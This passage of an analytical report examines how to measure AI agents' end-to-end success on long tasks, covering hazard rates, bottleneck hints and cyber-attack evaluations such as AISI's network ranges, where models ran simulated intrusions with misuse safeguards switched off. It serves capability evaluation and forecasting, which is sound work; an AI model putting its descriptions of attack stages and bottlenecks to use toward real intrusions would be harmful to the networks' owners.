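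Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete the same one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task of the same difficulty once. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is harder than the first, so two successes at one hour are more likely than one success at two hours. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's public data and found no model with a clearly falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, runs made at different times suggested a rising hazard for all five frontier models. In the newer release, such runs suggested a rise for three of the five frontier models that had enough of them. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence for a rise disappeared for all ten frontier models in the newer release.

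These results depend on strong assumptions, including that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. A rising hazard could mean that errors build up, or that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need. Testing the same task at several lengths would help distinguish these explanations.

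*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the hazard rises, based on measurements of reliability per step. Its projections are difficult to use, though. It gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The projection may average over agents or tasks with different reliabilities, in which case the problem of mixtures applies here too.

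### Many checks, few finished tasks

A similar argument about evenly spread failures comes from office work. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in business software, such as approving an expense claim in one program and recording the payment in another. Most tasks took more than 100 actions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 43.9% of the available points for correct results but got everything right in only four of the 106 tasks (3.8%).

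Shi and colleagues explain the gap with what amounts to the product baseline with equal rates, in which an agent that passes each of N independent checks with probability p passes them all with probability p^N. At 95% per check, an agent would pass all 12 checks in a task only 54% of the time. They conclude that one should expect almost no completed tasks when the typical task has 10 to 20 checks and agents pass far fewer than 95% of them.

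The need to pass every check explains why the two scores differ, but treating the checks as independent predicts even less success than the model achieved. At a pass rate of 43.9%, an agent would pass 12 independent checks about once in 20,000 tasks. A completion rate of 3.8% would require a pass rate of about 76%. Part of this difference arises because some tasks are much easier than others. The average score was about 65% on tasks with six or fewer checks and 27% on those with 18 or more, so short tasks may account for most of the successes. Checks within a task also tend to pass or fail together, which makes a perfect result more likely than it would be if they were independent.

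Other results from the benchmark also contradict the even pattern. Every model that Shi and colleagues examined passed early checks more often than middle ones, and middle ones more often than late ones. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a customer record for a company but created one for a named person instead. It then attached two invoices, a payment and other entries to the wrong record. The check on the customer was worth one of the task's 33 points, but the mistake also caused the agent to fail four later checks worth a total of nine points. A table of failed checks would list five failures without showing that one error caused them all.

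Six of the nine models failed to create the company customer, but the three that did still got some invoices, payments or balances wrong. All nine might therefore have failed even if evaluators had supplied the correct customer record. Fixing one failure can reveal another, and a list of failed checks doesn't show how many would remain.

### A bottleneck that moved

Shao and colleagues tested a suspected bottleneck using the memory task described earlier, in which an agent has to observe a value and use it later. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished only 5 of its first 15 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro finished all 15. But Flash observed the value in only 6 of its runs and finished 5 of those, so 9 of its 10 failures happened before it observed the value.

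The researchers nevertheless began by testing a memory aid that reminded the agent of a value it had already observed. They compared matched runs with and without the reminder, but in only two of the five pairs did both runs get far enough to receive a message. All four of those runs succeeded, so the experiment provided almost no evidence about memory, though it confirmed that the obstacle came before the message.

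Records of the failed runs suggested that the agent had misunderstood how part of its environment worked. Shao and colleagues therefore wrote a hint that clarified this point without revealing the value, where to find it or what to do with it. They generated 92 versions of the task and planned to run each three times, once with the hint, once with a neutral message of the same length and once with no message. They set the messages, the order of the runs and the main analysis in advance.

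They later repeated the study with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same 92 versions and the same messages. The first four rows of the table compare matched pairs, excluding a few in which the test equipment failed. The last row covers all three kinds of run.

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Observed the value, with hint | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Observed the value, neutral message | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
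| Finished the task, with hint | 82 of 87 (94.3%) | 28 of 91 (30.8%) |
| Finished the task, neutral message | 56 of 87 (64.4%) | 40 of 91 (44.0%) |
| Finished after observing the value | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

The evidence of a bottleneck is strong for the older model. In 32 of the 87 pairs, only one of the two runs observed the value, and in 29 of those it was the run with the hint. If the hint had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than three times in a million. End-to-end success rose by almost exactly as much as exposure did.

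The agent finished 86 of the 88 runs in which it had the hint and observed the value. This suggests that the high success rate after exposure isn't due to the agent observing the value only in easy versions of the task, which it would have finished anyway. If it were, the extra runs in which the hint led the agent to observe the value should have failed more often.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The hint raised exposure by about 30 percentage points compared with the neutral message, but by about 23 compared with no message. Runs with no message reached exposure in about 72% of cases, more often than runs with the neutral message. The neutral message may have distracted the agent slightly, or the difference may be chance.

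The newer model almost always observed the value without help, and the hint made it less likely to do so. In 19 of the 20 pairs where the results differed, the run with the neutral message did better. End-to-end success also fell with the hint, from 44.0% to 30.8%, but that difference could be due to chance. Shao and colleagues did not establish why the hint hurt performance.

They also did not find out why Gemini 3.7 Flash failed in nearly two thirds of the runs in which it had observed the value. The cause could be one new bottleneck later in the task or several moderately difficult steps. The old diagnosis was clearly no use for the new model. An evaluator who measured only the new model's exposure, 98.9%, and assumed the older model's 97.6% success rate for everything afterwards would have predicted about 97% end-to-end success with the neutral message, but the actual rate was 44%.

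Exposure also changed the interpretation of Shao and colleagues' other three tasks, though the samples were small. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find a secret and use it later. It finished four of five short versions and two of five long ones. It found the secret in all five long runs but failed three of them at an additional search that the short version didn't require, so the lower completion rate isn't clear evidence of forgetting. Another task was meant to test whether agents would try again after two ambiguous results, but it couldn't do so because no agent encountered the second result in 20 runs. The remaining task, on recovering from a failed plan, was too easy to reveal any bottleneck, because the two Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in all 30 runs.

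### Why hints are hard to interpret

Larger security benchmarks also use hints to look for bottlenecks, usually with less control over what changes. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu and colleagues gave agents one of three levels of information. For web applications, the lowest level gave only the address, the next added which pages had a weakness, and the highest added the general type of weakness. For company networks, the lowest level gave only an entry address, the next added a map of the network, and the highest added details of particular weaknesses. The network tasks focused on what happens after initial access, although agents still had to get into the entry machine themselves.

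The best system was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When given more information, its success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% on network tasks. These rates are shares of separate targets, so they don't measure how often the system completed a full chain.

Liu and colleagues report that finding the weak pages is a major bottleneck in the web tasks. Most agents improved considerably when they were told which pages to examine. Also telling them the type of weakness helped less. GPT-5.5 found fewer of the weaknesses that were harder to reach, detecting 35% of those two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six interactions away.

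Even so, the best system failed on two thirds of the web targets after receiving the hints. If the hints did nothing but lead it to each weakness, its success rate after finding one would be 33.0%, and its unaided rate of 16.1% would imply that it found about half of them by itself. Exploiting a weakness would then have been harder for it than finding one, and it would still fail on most targets even if it found every weakness.

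That calculation assumes the hints helped only with the search, but they almost certainly did more. They also saved steps, since agents had 150 for each web application and one that would have spent 120 of them searching could use those for something else. The hints also removed doubt about whether a page was worth further effort, and knowing the type of weakness helps an agent use it. The weaknesses an agent finds unaided may be the easier ones to use, which would bias the calculation in the other direction.

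The rise of 14.6 percentage points with the network hints shows that the missing knowledge mattered, but this gain is even harder to assign to one stage. A map alone helped several agents little, and the clearer gains came with the most detailed information. That information could show an agent which machines mattered, what was wrong with them and where to find something it would need later. It also helped agents ignore distractions, because 113 of the 156 machines in the networks played no part in the intended attacks.

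Shao and colleagues handled this better by changing one piece of information, adding a neutral message for comparison and measuring the stage that the hint was meant to affect. Even then, their hint had opposite effects on two models from the same developer. If performance falls after a hint, the agent may therefore still have had difficulty at that stage, because the hint may have caused a new difficulty.

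### What an average number of steps hides

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) often summarises an agent's performance on long attacks by the average number of steps it completes. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

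An average of 22 steps isn't necessarily a typical result. The three complete runs contributed 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Those seven could all have stopped near step 18 because of one bottleneck, or at seven different steps, with the same average and the same number of complete runs.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and an agent finished 30% of the time, it would pass each step about 96.3% of the time. It would average about 18 steps over all its runs and about 12 in the runs it failed. Mythos Preview averaged more than 12 steps in its failed runs, which may be because the harder steps came later in the attack. But seven failed runs are too few to rule out chance, and the calculation assumes that agents complete the steps strictly in order. The token limit may also have ended some runs early, since AISI found that performance was still improving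 at the limit of 100 million tokens. A list of where and why each run stopped would be much more informative than the average.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, but Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come first and never reached that equipment. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Reading the first result as a lack of industrial skill would have given little warning of this improvement.

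AISI's latest results, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), come from its hardest range so far, which has stronger security than The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

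The newer models could have gone from always failing to always succeeding through small improvements at every stage just as easily as by overcoming a single obstacle. An agent that passes each of 30 stages 90% of the time completes the chain in about 4% of runs. Raising every stage to 99.5% raises end-to-end success to about 86%. In a dozen runs, the first agent would most likely never succeed and the second would succeed nearly every time, although neither finds any one stage harder than the rest.

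Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy also has no route that AISI deliberately planted. This makes it a better test of whether an agent can find its own way, but harder to forecast stage by stage, because evaluators can't be sure in advance which milestones a successful run will pass. The result also has limits as a measure of end-to-end success. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was defending the network. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the test measured what the models can do, not what they would do for an ordinary user.

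### Steps that are costly for people

In 2025, Google DeepMind proposed a different way to find important steps. Evaluators using its framework start with attack chains drawn from real incidents and identify the parts that require the most time, skill or money from human attackers. They then focus on whether AI could reduce those requirements. The reasoning is that a demanding step limits how many people can carry out an attack and how often, so making it much less demanding could matter even if an AI agent can't complete the rest of the chain.

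A time-consuming step for a person need not be a bottleneck for the agent. Suppose a person needs three hours to repair the rainfall table and one hour for all the other work. An agent that can only repair tables cuts the person's work from four hours to one, while an agent that can do everything except the repair saves only one hour. Working alone, both agents would have an end-to-end success rate of zero, and the second would rank higher by number of stages completed.

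The framework therefore addresses how much an agent helps a person who can do the remaining steps, which an end-to-end forecast leaves out. It is less useful for predicting whether the agent can finish alone. Steps that are slow for people may be easy for a model, and an agent can fail at something a person would barely count as a step, such as noticing that it has created the wrong kind of customer record. To forecast autonomous success, evaluators still have to measure where agents fail, and do so again for each new model.
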